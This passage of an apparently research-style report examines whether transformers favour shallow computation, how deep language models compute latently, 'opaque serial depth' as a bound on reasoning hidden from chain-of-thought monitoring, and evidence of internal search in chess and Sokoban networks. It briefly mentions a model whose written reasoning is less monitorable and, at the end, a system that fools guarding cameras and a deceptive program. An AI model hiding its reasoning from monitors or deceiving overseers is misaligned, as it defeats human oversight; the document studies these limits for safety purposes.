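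Before training from random weights, researchers would have to show that the sequential algorithm works in these networks and that ordinary training can maintain it. They could train a 32-layer network with an extra target that makes the vector at position t hold the t-th state after layer t, for every t up to 16. They would use patching and probes to confirm that the network uses these states, then remove the extra target and continue with ordinary training. They should do the same for the associative algorithm and, on S3, for the constant-depth one. If a network can't maintain an algorithm it has already learned, the absence of that algorithm in networks trained from random weights is weak evidence of a preference for speed.

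A weakness of this check is that a network that makes no mistakes gets almost no signal from its training data, so nearly any solution could stay in place for a long time. The researchers would need to add small random changes to the weights and train for at least as long as a network takes to learn the task from scratch. They would also have to distinguish a network that drifts to a faster algorithm from one that stops working.

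The researchers could also build a network that runs the sequential and associative algorithms side by side and averages their answers, then continue training it to see which one remains. Gradient descent would not have to find either algorithm or get from one to the other.

The explanations make different predictions about these tests. The table assumes that a speed prior penalizes serial depth:

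| Test, with 16 steps | Too few layers | Speed prior | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, 8 layers | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut, or failure to learn |
| Random weights, 32 layers | Sequential algorithm, using about 16 layers | Shortcut, using about four layers for S5 and two for S3 | Whichever algorithm training reaches first, probably a shortcut, with variation between runs |
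| Random weights, 64 layers | Same as with 32 | Same as with 32 | Possibly a different algorithm, or more failed runs |
| Start from the sequential algorithm, 32 layers | It stays | The network drifts to a shortcut | It stays |
| Start with both algorithms, 32 layers | Either can survive | The shortcut survives | Either can survive |
| Random weights, one set shared by all 32 layers | Sequential algorithm | Shortcut | Sequential algorithm more often than with separate weights |

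The second row distinguishes a speed prior from the explanation that transformers choose parallel algorithms because they have too few layers. The fourth and fifth rows distinguish a speed prior from ease of learning, since the transformer already has the sequential algorithm at the start.

Weight decay may favour algorithms that use fewer layers, so it could cause a drift toward the shortcut by itself. The researchers should therefore repeat the tests without weight decay, and also with shared weights. If the drift disappeared without weight decay, the preference would come from a setting that developers choose.

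A speed prior that counted only useful operations would favour the sequential algorithm, which needs 15 merges here, while the associative one needs 49. It would then make the same prediction in the second row as the explanation based on too few layers. The 8-layer networks could not separate the two explanations, since the sequential algorithm does not fit in them. Researchers could separate them by asking only for the final state, because both algorithms would then need 15 merges and a preference for fewer operations would favour neither.

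## Whether larger language models compute in more sequential steps

Released language models allow a rougher version of this comparison, because developers publish them in families where the larger models usually have more layers. If only a shortage of layers kept networks from computing in sequence, deeper models should complete longer chains of steps in one forward pass, but if training is biased toward minimal depth, the extra layers should add few steps.

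Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared 132 open models and found that depth strongly predicted higher benchmark scores, even after they accounted for width. But the scores don't show whether the extra layers compute further intermediate results or perform the same calculation in smaller increments.

### What the later layers do

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They repeated the main experiments on other Llama models and on Alibaba's Qwen 3 series.

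To find out which layers depend on each other, they ran a prompt through the model and recorded what each layer added to the vectors. They then ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much the additions of each later layer changed:

change = ‖a_l − ā_l‖ / ‖a_l‖,

where a_l is what layer l added in the ordinary run and ā_l is what it added in the run with the skipped layer. A value of 0 means that layer l did the same thing both times. In a step-by-step calculation, skipping one layer would disrupt every step after it. Some layers might matter only rarely, so Csordás and colleagues kept the largest change over all positions and prompts.

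Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers did much more than skipping one in the second half did. But layers in the second half mattered about as much for the model's predictions as those in the first, so they seem to make useful but mostly independent adjustments.

In another version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect only at later positions, to test whether the model reuses what the layer computes there. Almost no layers in the second half of the model had an effect, apart from a few at the very top. They also used the logit lens, a technique that turns the vector after any layer into a prediction, as though that layer were the last. From around the middle of the model, these early predictions moved steadily closer to the final one. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines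 information, while the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token.

Part of this pattern may arise because every layer adds to the same vector, which tends to grow. An addition of a given size therefore changes the vector less in later layers. A network could compensate with larger weights in those layers, but weight decay discourages that. Qwen 3 32B is an exception to the pattern. Its early layers seem to work independently of each other, and it starts combining information across positions only at around layer 40.

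### Problems with more steps

When one step of a calculation uses the result of another, it has to happen in a later layer. Csordás and colleagues tested for this ordering by replacing a token's vector with an average vector at a chosen layer, which erased whatever the model had stored there. If the answer barely changed, the model had already finished using that token.

In the Llama models, all the numbers in an arithmetic problem such as 5 + 7 + 2 + 4 stayed important until about the middle of the network, then stopped mattering at about the same point. A model that worked from left to right would finish with the 5 and the 7 several layers before it finished with the 4. The result was less clear for a question that required two facts, but there was still no sign that the second half of the network did useful work on it.

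A parallel algorithm would explain the arithmetic result, since a network can add many numbers in a few rounds. Chains of facts are harder to handle in parallel. Csordás and colleagues therefore also used MQuAKE, a set of questions with a known number of hops, where each hop is a fact that the model can look up only once it has the previous one. They added mathematics problems sorted by difficulty, and summarized the model's use of its layers in a depth score,

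d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l,

where e_l measures how much skipping layer l affects later layers at later positions. If layers 10, 20 and 30 had effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score would be 17, and if the effects were in the opposite order, it would be 23. The score did not rise with the number of hops or with difficulty.

These tests used 20 random examples for each number of hops and each level of difficulty, so they could miss a small shift. They also can't reveal extra steps that a model fails to perform. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle how the models solve these problems.

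Their experiments with small networks suggest that training data affects how a network uses its layers. In transformers with 244 million parameters trained from scratch on arithmetic alone, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, judging by four examples inspected by eye. The effect was stronger in networks that share weights across layers. It was also stronger when the networks were trained to predict only the answers, probably because they no longer had to use capacity on the unpredictable text of the questions. On one set of problems longer than those in training, this change raised accuracy from 36% to 63% for the network with shared weights and from 41% to 48% for the ordinary one. By contrast, 10,000 steps of further training on arithmetic barely changed how Llama 3.2 3B used its layers.

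Ordinary transformers can learn to use more layers for longer calculations. If large language models don't, the cause may be their training text rather than a bias that all transformers share.

### The same calculation over more layers

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a deeper model computes something new or spreads the same computation over more layers. They used two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. For each of the 1,344 possible pairs of layers, one layer from each model, they trained a linear map, which predicts each number in the larger model's vector as a weighted sum of the numbers in the smaller model's vector.

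Layers at the same relative depth in the smaller and larger models matched best. For example, layer 14 of 28 would correspond to about layer 24 of 48. If the larger model had run the smaller one's calculation and then done more computation, its last 20 or so layers should have been hard to predict from the smaller model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model probably takes smaller steps toward the same result.

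The maps took 80 GPU-days to train, and they cover only this pair of models. Their error is also measured over the whole vector, so a map could look accurate even if it missed a new intermediate result, which might occupy only a few of the vector's thousands of directions.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) makes a theoretical distinction between two uses of depth. In compositional assembly, layers build increasingly abstract results from earlier ones. In incremental refinement, layers move along a smooth path, and adding more makes the approximation more accurate, just as a polygon with more sides is closer to a circle. Refinement would let deeper models score better without taking more sequential steps.

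Measurements across a whole model family leave the same uncertainty. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Here effective depth means the number of layers that build new intermediate results before the model turns to refining its prediction. Hu and colleagues estimated it in three ways:

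- The direction measure compares each layer's addition with the vector it adds to. In the middle layers the two tend to point in opposite directions, which suggests that the layers are replacing information. Effective depth is the point at which they begin to agree.
- The distance measure uses the logit lens and finds the layer at which the distance between the early and the final prediction drops below half its maximum.
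- The overlap measure finds the layer at which the five likeliest tokens in the early prediction first share more than 30% with the final five.

The table gives the results for the base models, which had no training in long written reasoning. Each range covers three tasks: everyday language understanding, grade-school mathematics and a high-school mathematics contest.

| Parameters | Layers | Direction measure | Distance measure | Overlap measure |
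|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 | 20–23 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 11–16 | 23 | 24 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 27–30 | 40–42 | 45 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 43–46 | 57–60 | 59–61 |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that the share of working layers hardly changes. They number layers from 0, so by the direction measure the share is 17 of 28 layers (61%) in the smallest model and 69% to 73% in the largest. On this reading, a substantial part of every model's depth goes to refinement, and larger models have more layers that build nothing new.

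In the same measurements, the number of working layers rose from 17 to between 44 and 47, slightly faster than the total number of layers. This counts somewhat against a bias toward minimal depth. In the image classifiers that Galanti and colleagues trained, effective depth levelled off as they added layers, but in these language models it kept growing. The difference may come from the task, since predicting text is more open-ended than sorting photographs into ten classes, and extra depth may always improve the predictions. Effective depth also seems to follow the number of layers more than the number of parameters, since the two smallest models have the same number of layers and mostly the same effective depth.

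Both readings are uncertain because the measures disagree. For the largest model on grade-school mathematics, the direction measure gives 46, the distance measure 57 and the overlap measure 59, which would leave very few layers for refinement. For one small model with reasoning training, the distance measure gives 20 on the language task, 24 on the contest problems and 1 on grade-school mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

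They also found little difference in the number of layers used for easy and hard tasks. By the direction measure, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter base models used three more layers on contest problems than on the language task, and the smallest model used no more.

### Chains of facts in one forward pass

Questions that require finding one fact before the next give more direct evidence of sequential steps. For example, to answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model must find the age, 86, before it can find the element, radon. If the model has to answer immediately, it must do both steps inside its layers, which researchers call latent reasoning.

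A model may reach a correct answer through a statistical shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" without working out the year, because the actress and the country often appear together in its training text. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

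Testing models on invented facts avoids the problem more thoroughly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments that taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Models therefore do some genuine two-step reasoning within a forward pass, but it depends on how they learned the facts.

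Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested later models on new questions about real facts, chosen so that guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. In one three-hop question, the model had to give the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium's atomic number is 34, Kansas was the 34th state, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly.

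In some runs, Greenblatt added filler tokens after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. They contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, best result | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | 9.7 | – | 3.9 |
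| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so he counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that undisclosed reasoning greatly inflated its scores at a bit less than 10%. The newest models he tested date from late 2025, so the results don't cover later ones.

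The improvement since GPT-4 is large, but it doesn't directly measure sequential steps. Filler tokens nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions without adding any layers. Filler positions have the same layers as any other position, and because the filler text is fixed in advance, it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. The gain must come from more parallel work or from better use of the existing layers. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports a smaller effect on fairly easy competition mathematics, where filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%.

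Models handle parallel lookups much better than chains of lookups. Greenblatt also asked them to recall and add up several unrelated numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of symphonies a composer wrote. Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably follow a chain of four lookups, but when adding six numbers it came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, even though half the totals were 288 or more.

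The shortage of sequential steps may depend more on where a model stores its facts than on how many layers it has. If a model stores the elements in layers before the one where it works out Tesla's age, it can't use them for the second step unless a later layer stores them too. When Greenblatt wrote the necessary facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Attention can look up an entry in the prompt at any layer, so the model no longer needed duplicate facts in its weights.

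Even these successes don't show that the model took four steps in sequence. Each table records where one hop sends every possible starting value, like the lists in the associative algorithm. A model could merge the tables in pairs and cover four hops in two rounds, though that would take much more parallel work than following a single chain. Telling the two methods apart requires evidence from inside the model. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines the common assumption that a model computes the hops in order across its layers, which would put Tesla's age in earlier layers than radon.

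### Opaque serial depth

Effective depth estimates how many layers a model uses, while opaque serial depth is a limit on the sequential work a model could do without showing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of operations between points a person can interpret. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token counts as such a point, so a long answer has the same opaque serial depth as a single forward pass.

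They calculated upper bounds on the depth of four of Google's Gemma 3 models: 4,490 elementary operations for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. A model with 27 times as many parameters can therefore have only 2.6 times the depth. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token uses only some of the MLPs, adding parameters can have even less effect on depth. Their automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion active for each token, and 11,268 for the ordinary 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

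The design of a network can matter far more than its size. The table applies Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis to a network with 80 layers that produces 10,000 tokens. It counts only layers and recurrent updates and leaves out the logarithmic factors:

| Design | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | 80 |
| Network with a recurrent state that passes from token to token | 10,080 |
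| Transformer that feeds its final vectors back in place of text | 800,000 |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No fixed limit |

Common linear recurrent networks have much less depth than the second row suggests, because a circuit can compute their updates in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues put their depth only moderately above that of a comparable transformer.

The result also depends on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, produces text by revising a whole passage over several steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model's opaque serial depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can interpret the intermediate drafts. If they can't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which is usually 12 to 16 and at most 48. Sheffield and colleagues classify the depth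 as high because the model passes hidden vectors from step to step alongside the drafts.

Sheffield and colleagues count text as interpretable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material and no later change to the model turned the tokens into a code for something else. This rule lets developers calculate the depth before training begins, so the result does not change if training later makes the written reasoning hard to follow.

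By this measure, open-weight models have become deeper only slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Because depth has grown slowly, added layers probably don't account for all the progress on two-hop questions since GPT-4. The slow growth also isn't evidence of a speed prior, because developers chose those depths before training.

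### What written reasoning changes

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and each token they write starts another forward pass. A 64-layer model that writes 5,000 tokens can apply up to 320,000 layers in sequence, with at most 64 of them hidden between one token and the next. Going from 28 layers to 64 adds few sequential steps compared with writing a few thousand tokens.

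Hu and colleagues found no sign that reasoning training teaches models to use more of their layers in each pass. They compared the Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had further trained for long written reasoning. By the direction measure, the effective depth of the 32-billion-parameter model was 43 to 46 before this training and 42 to 46 after it. The further-trained models' better reasoning seems to come from writing longer text.

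Effective depth therefore measures a shrinking share of a reasoning model's sequential computation. A model could solve a problem with 500 dependent steps by performing one step per token, and every forward pass would look shallow. So shallow forward passes don't show that training prevents long sequential computation, since that computation can happen across tokens.

The split between reasoning in written text and reasoning within the layers can also shift. Sheffield and colleagues mention a method that trains a model to perform several written steps in one forward pass. Since the network keeps the same layers, its opaque serial depth doesn't change, but its effective depth might rise. Looped models can increase opaque serial depth itself. OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the increase over its more recent models could be larger if those were shallower than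 GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues consider an increase of two or three times possible. They also note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models, though the cause is unclear.

### How to tell a new algorithm from a stretched one

A share of working layers can't show whether a larger model takes more steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers give the same sequential task to a 28-layer model and to three possible 56-layer models:

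| Model | Layers after which a new intermediate result appears | Steps covered by then |
|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 6, 12, 18 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 56 layers, same calculation stretched out | 12, 24, 36 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 56 layers, more sequential steps | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 56 layers, associative algorithm | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 |

All four use 64% of their layers, so Hu and colleagues' ratio would be the same for each. They differ in how many steps the model covers and how many layers it uses per step.

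Researchers could measure both with a task such as tracking a series of swaps, where the prompt contains everything the model needs and the correct state after every swap is known. They would use probes to locate each intermediate state and patching to check that the model relies on it, as Liang and colleagues did with their looped networks.

A test would need models that differ in depth but not in width or training data. Released models usually differ in all three, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of depth. The problems would have to include some that the shallowest model can solve and others that are much too hard for it, and each model would have to answer immediately, without filler tokens.

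The longest series each model can handle would provide a second check. When the number of layers doubles, that length stays the same if the larger model only spreads the same calculation over more layers, and roughly doubles if it uses the new layers for further sequential steps. With the associative algorithm, the length would double with each additional round of merging, which takes only six layers in this example.

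## Whether learned heuristics show that a network does no internal search

The number of steps a network can take in one forward pass matters to alignment researchers mainly because long hidden computation could include planning. The argument that shortcuts make hidden planning unlikely has four steps:

1. Networks learn shortcuts on some tasks that also have a step-by-step solution.
2. They do so because training has a general preference for shallow or cheap computation.
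3. The same preference keeps networks from learning internal search.
4. Trained systems therefore do not pursue goals by searching for ways to reach them.

The automata experiments support the claim that networks learn shortcuts. A general preference for fast computation is much less certain, because limited depth and training difficulty explain many of the same results, and looped networks slowed down when they had more loops than they needed. Whether training keeps networks from learning search is a separate question, which researchers can investigate by looking inside networks trained on tasks where search would help.

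The usual alternative to search is a collection of heuristics. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay on how to interpret neural networks, defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as a logical test or a table lookup. Networks that rely on many heuristics are the best evidence for the argument against internal search.

### Arithmetic and Othello as collections of rules

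Language models seem to do arithmetic without using the well-known exact algorithms. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Its main example was Llama 3 8B, which reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

Patching identifies the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic prompts. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network build the answer there. Many of the important hidden units in those MLPs respond to simple patterns. One unit in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Other units respond to patterns in the inputs, such as an even first number.

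A network can combine many weak hints into an answer that no single unit computes. Suppose one unit boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results that end in 8, and a third boosts results from 120 to 160. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. The units can work in parallel, so this method needs little serial depth, but unlike an exact shortcut, it is sometimes wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues measured how much of the model's behaviour these parts explain:

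- They replaced everything outside the identified heads and MLPs with average activity. The model kept 96% of its score for the correct answer.
- About 200 hidden units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep performance high.
- Of the 3,200 most important units for each operation, 91% matched at least one kind of rule.
- Switching off all the units for one kind of rule lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, on problems where the rule applied.

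The 96% figure applies to the heads and whole MLPs, not the rules. Nikankin and colleagues counted a unit as matching a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicted, so many matches are approximate. They chose the kinds of rule themselves, and they acknowledge that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

They also followed the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B. Such rules were already present at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and at every later checkpoint, removing 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The model therefore did not switch from an exact algorithm to rules, at least not after that first checkpoint.

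The board game Othello gives a similar result on a task closer to the automata. The board is a state, and each move changes it by a fixed rule, flipping the opponent's pieces that lie in a straight line between the new piece and another piece of the same colour. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Updating the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, so the sequential algorithm does not fit in the network's eight layers.

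Interpretability researchers who examined Othello-GPT in 2024 found that it reconstructs the board with many local rules. One rule says roughly that if a player moves to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers usually correct the mistake. In the second half of the network, hidden units detect arrangements of pieces that make a particular move legal. Units in three of the eight layers detect 75% of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly, and 91% under a looser standard.

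Switching off one of these units usually changed the probability of the move by only 1 or 2 percentage points. In the last layer, where the units suppress moves, the effect was about 15 points. The researchers considered a bag of heuristics the best explanation, but they could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm. They had not rebuilt the network's behaviour from the rules they found, which would have been a much stronger test.

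A large number of local rules may also be an algorithm running in parallel. An ordinary program for finding legal moves goes through the squares one at a time and checks the lines that lead away from each. If a network did all these checks at once, it would look like hundreds of unrelated units. So the difference between an algorithm and a collection of heuristics depends partly on whether a short description generates all the rules.

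Neither subtraction nor Othello-GPT's training task rewards search. A subtraction has one answer, and Othello-GPT learned from random moves, so it never had to choose a good one. These results show that networks can rely on heuristics when heuristics are sufficient. A fair test of whether networks search internally needs a task that rewards looking ahead.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. The full engine runs an explicit search over possible moves and replies. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only its policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. This network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move in a single forward pass. Without the engine's search, it still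 has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about this third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they altered each board slightly, in a way that changed the network's preference but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched the vector for one square from the altered board into the run on the original. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most influential other square would have reduced it only to about 37%.

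One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, removing that single connection reduced the odds at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18% would. A probe could also predict the third move from the network's vectors with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

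Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead along one line of play, but they did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which internal search also requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about equal probability. Patching the activations on the square where one line's third move lands often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing the two.

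Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was only weakly readable. The head that links the third move to the first seems to do the same for later moves, which suggests a reusable mechanism. Still, Cruz acknowledges that the results can't show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

The network was unusually likely to learn look-ahead, because its developers trained it on the results of explicit searches by an earlier version of the engine and because chess rewards look-ahead more than most tasks do. Jenner and colleagues also chose positions where they expected to find it. Their result shows that training can produce look-ahead within 15 layers, but it doesn't show how often a network uses it in ordinary positions.

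Later layers can also override the result of look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to Leela to see which move it would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but finally chose a different one. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used gave similar results on these puzzles, so look-ahead seemed to be working normally.

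The late layers favoured safer play, but many of the winning moves were sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's vectors in a direction that made it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously abandoned. A network can look ahead and still make a mistake that look-ahead would have prevented, so a wrong answer does not show that it has no look-ahead, and finding look-ahead inside it does not show that it will act on the result.

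### Planning in Sokoban networks

The evidence from Sokoban goes further, because researchers have described much of the mechanism. Pushing a box into a corner can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, so players need to plan. The networks studied learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in model of the game. Each runs its three layers three times before every move, which gives it about nine layers of sequential computation, and carries its internal state from one move to the next.

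In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Across the board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

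The network revised its routes as it computed. In one example, it began with an appealing route, dropped it because it was blocked, and formed a longer one. It extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, building several parts at the same time, which Bush and colleagues compare to a parallel search from both ends. Their evidence about how plans form consists mostly of examples, but they also changed the plans inside the network and found that its behaviour changed to match.

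A network may plan without searching. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. The paper reports finding a plan in a network of this type that could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But it reports no sign that the network stored a value for each of several plans, and concludes, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense.

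A later study of the mechanism makes that conclusion less secure. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that particular parts of the network's state, which they call path channels, store the direction in which a box will leave each square. The network builds and revises routes in these channels with a few operations:

- It marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
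- It extends each route a little at a time, preferring to continue straight ahead over turning.
- It puts negative values at obstacles. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route take its place.
- Where two routes compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

In one level, a box could reach its target by going either down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the network's state, and after a few rounds of computation only one remained. When the researchers removed the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. Representing both routes and then selecting one meets this report's definition of internal search if erasing blocked routes counts as evaluating them.

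The network favours short routes because they usually connect a box to its target first, not because it scores routes the way a textbook search would. Each move in the game costs 0.1 points, but the activations do not record a route's length. That may be why the earlier study found no separate value for each plan. Most of the network's ability to solve puzzles depends on the path channels. Erasing their stored values lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other channels lowered it by 10.5%. The path channels outnumbered the others, but erasing only as many path channels as there were other channels still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

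Every operation in this mechanism is a simple local rule. One rule extends a route to the next square, another stops it at a wall, and a third makes competing directions suppress each other. Someone who examined the rules one at a time could conclude that the network uses a collection of heuristics and miss the search, which comes from applying the rules repeatedly to the same state.

The network also learned to take extra time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it sometimes walks in circles before making a move it can't undo, and that its plan changes 60% faster during these detours. Adding six steps of thinking time at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. Walking in circles loses points, but the resulting plan can gain more than the detour loses. This is evidence against a general pressure toward fast computation, because training produced a behaviour that gives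 the network more serial steps despite the penalty.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Chess and Sokoban networks are much smaller and more specialized than language models. The closest comparable evidence in a released language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it writes rhyming poetry. Before the model starts a line, it identifies words that could rhyme at the end, and these candidates affect how it writes the whole line.

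If a poem's first line ends in "night", a language model might consider "light" and "sight" before writing the first word of the next line, then build a sentence that can end in one of them. Considering several candidates and a future outcome are two parts of internal search. This doesn't need a long chain of steps, because the model can look up possible rhymes in parallel and has many more forward passes to work toward the ending as it writes the line. A model could therefore plan a rhyme even if training strongly favours shallow computation, so rhyme planning is weak evidence about whether the model could plan something that depends on ten earlier decisions.

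### Why shortcuts say little about search

The current state and input determine each step of a semiautomaton simulation, so a network has no alternatives to compare. A search involves comparing alternatives, most of which turn out not to matter. The automata experiments therefore test whether a network learns to skip forced steps, but not whether it learns to avoid considering alternatives.

Search also puts very different demands on depth and width. Suppose a chess program examines every sequence of moves up to a certain length, with 30 legal moves in each position. It needs one stage of computation for each move it looks ahead, one to score the final positions, and one per move to pass the best scores back. The table also shows a program that uses a heuristic to keep only the two most promising moves in each position:

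| Moves ahead | Stages in sequence | Positions if it examines all 30 moves | Positions if it examines two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 27,930 | 14 |
| 5 | 11 | About 25 million | 62 |
| 7 | 15 | About 23 billion | 254 |

The number of stages grows slowly and is the same for both programs. A preference for low serial depth would therefore limit how far a network looks ahead, but not how many alternatives it considers at each point. A preference for less total computation would mostly limit the number of alternatives.

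A network of fixed width is limited in total computation. Leela's policy network has 64 vectors of length 768, or 49,152 numbers, at each layer. Representing every position three moves ahead separately would leave fewer than two numbers for each. A network that searches within a forward pass therefore needs good heuristics to decide which possibilities to represent.

Conventional chess engines combine heuristics with search. In the full Leela engine, one output of the neural network suggests which moves to explore and another predicts who will win from the resulting positions. Both outputs are heuristics in the ordinary sense, and the engine uses them in an explicit search. Researchers who find many heuristics in a network therefore still need to establish whether the network uses them to choose an action directly or to propose and evaluate options. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* recommends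 treating heuristics as the basic units of a network's computation, but does not conclude that language models never search.

A model can also search in the text it generates. Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought and is then trained on the successful ones by reinforcement learning. Shallow forward passes therefore don't rule out search, just as they don't rule out long calculations. Monitoring the text would reveal such a search if the text accurately reflects what the model is doing, but shortcut experiments don't test whether it does.

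The findings give some reason to doubt that an ordinary transformer deliberates serially for long within a single pass. Leela's look-ahead fades at around the seventh move even though its developers trained it on search results. The Sokoban network extends its routes gradually and takes extra time when it needs to plan further. Both results are consistent with either limited depth or a preference for speed, and neither shows that the limit would stay the same in a network with more layers or loops. Sandmann and colleagues also found that removing Leela's last four layers cut its rating in their tournament from 2,268 to 1,082, so this network seems to use its later layers. Some of that loss may occur because the network's results are not yet in the form that the output stage expects.

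### Goals without search

A network that never searched could still behave as though it were pursuing a goal, because training can find good actions in advance and store them as rules. For example, a chess network that recognized every position from training and recalled a strong move for it would usually play to win without ever comparing two moves.

The late layers of the chess network Leela store a preference for safe play, which affects its moves in many positions and can override a winning line the network has already found. A harmful tendency could work the same way. A system that has learned to fool the cameras guarding a diamond needs no hidden plan, and a deceptive program with a stored pretence also does little planning.

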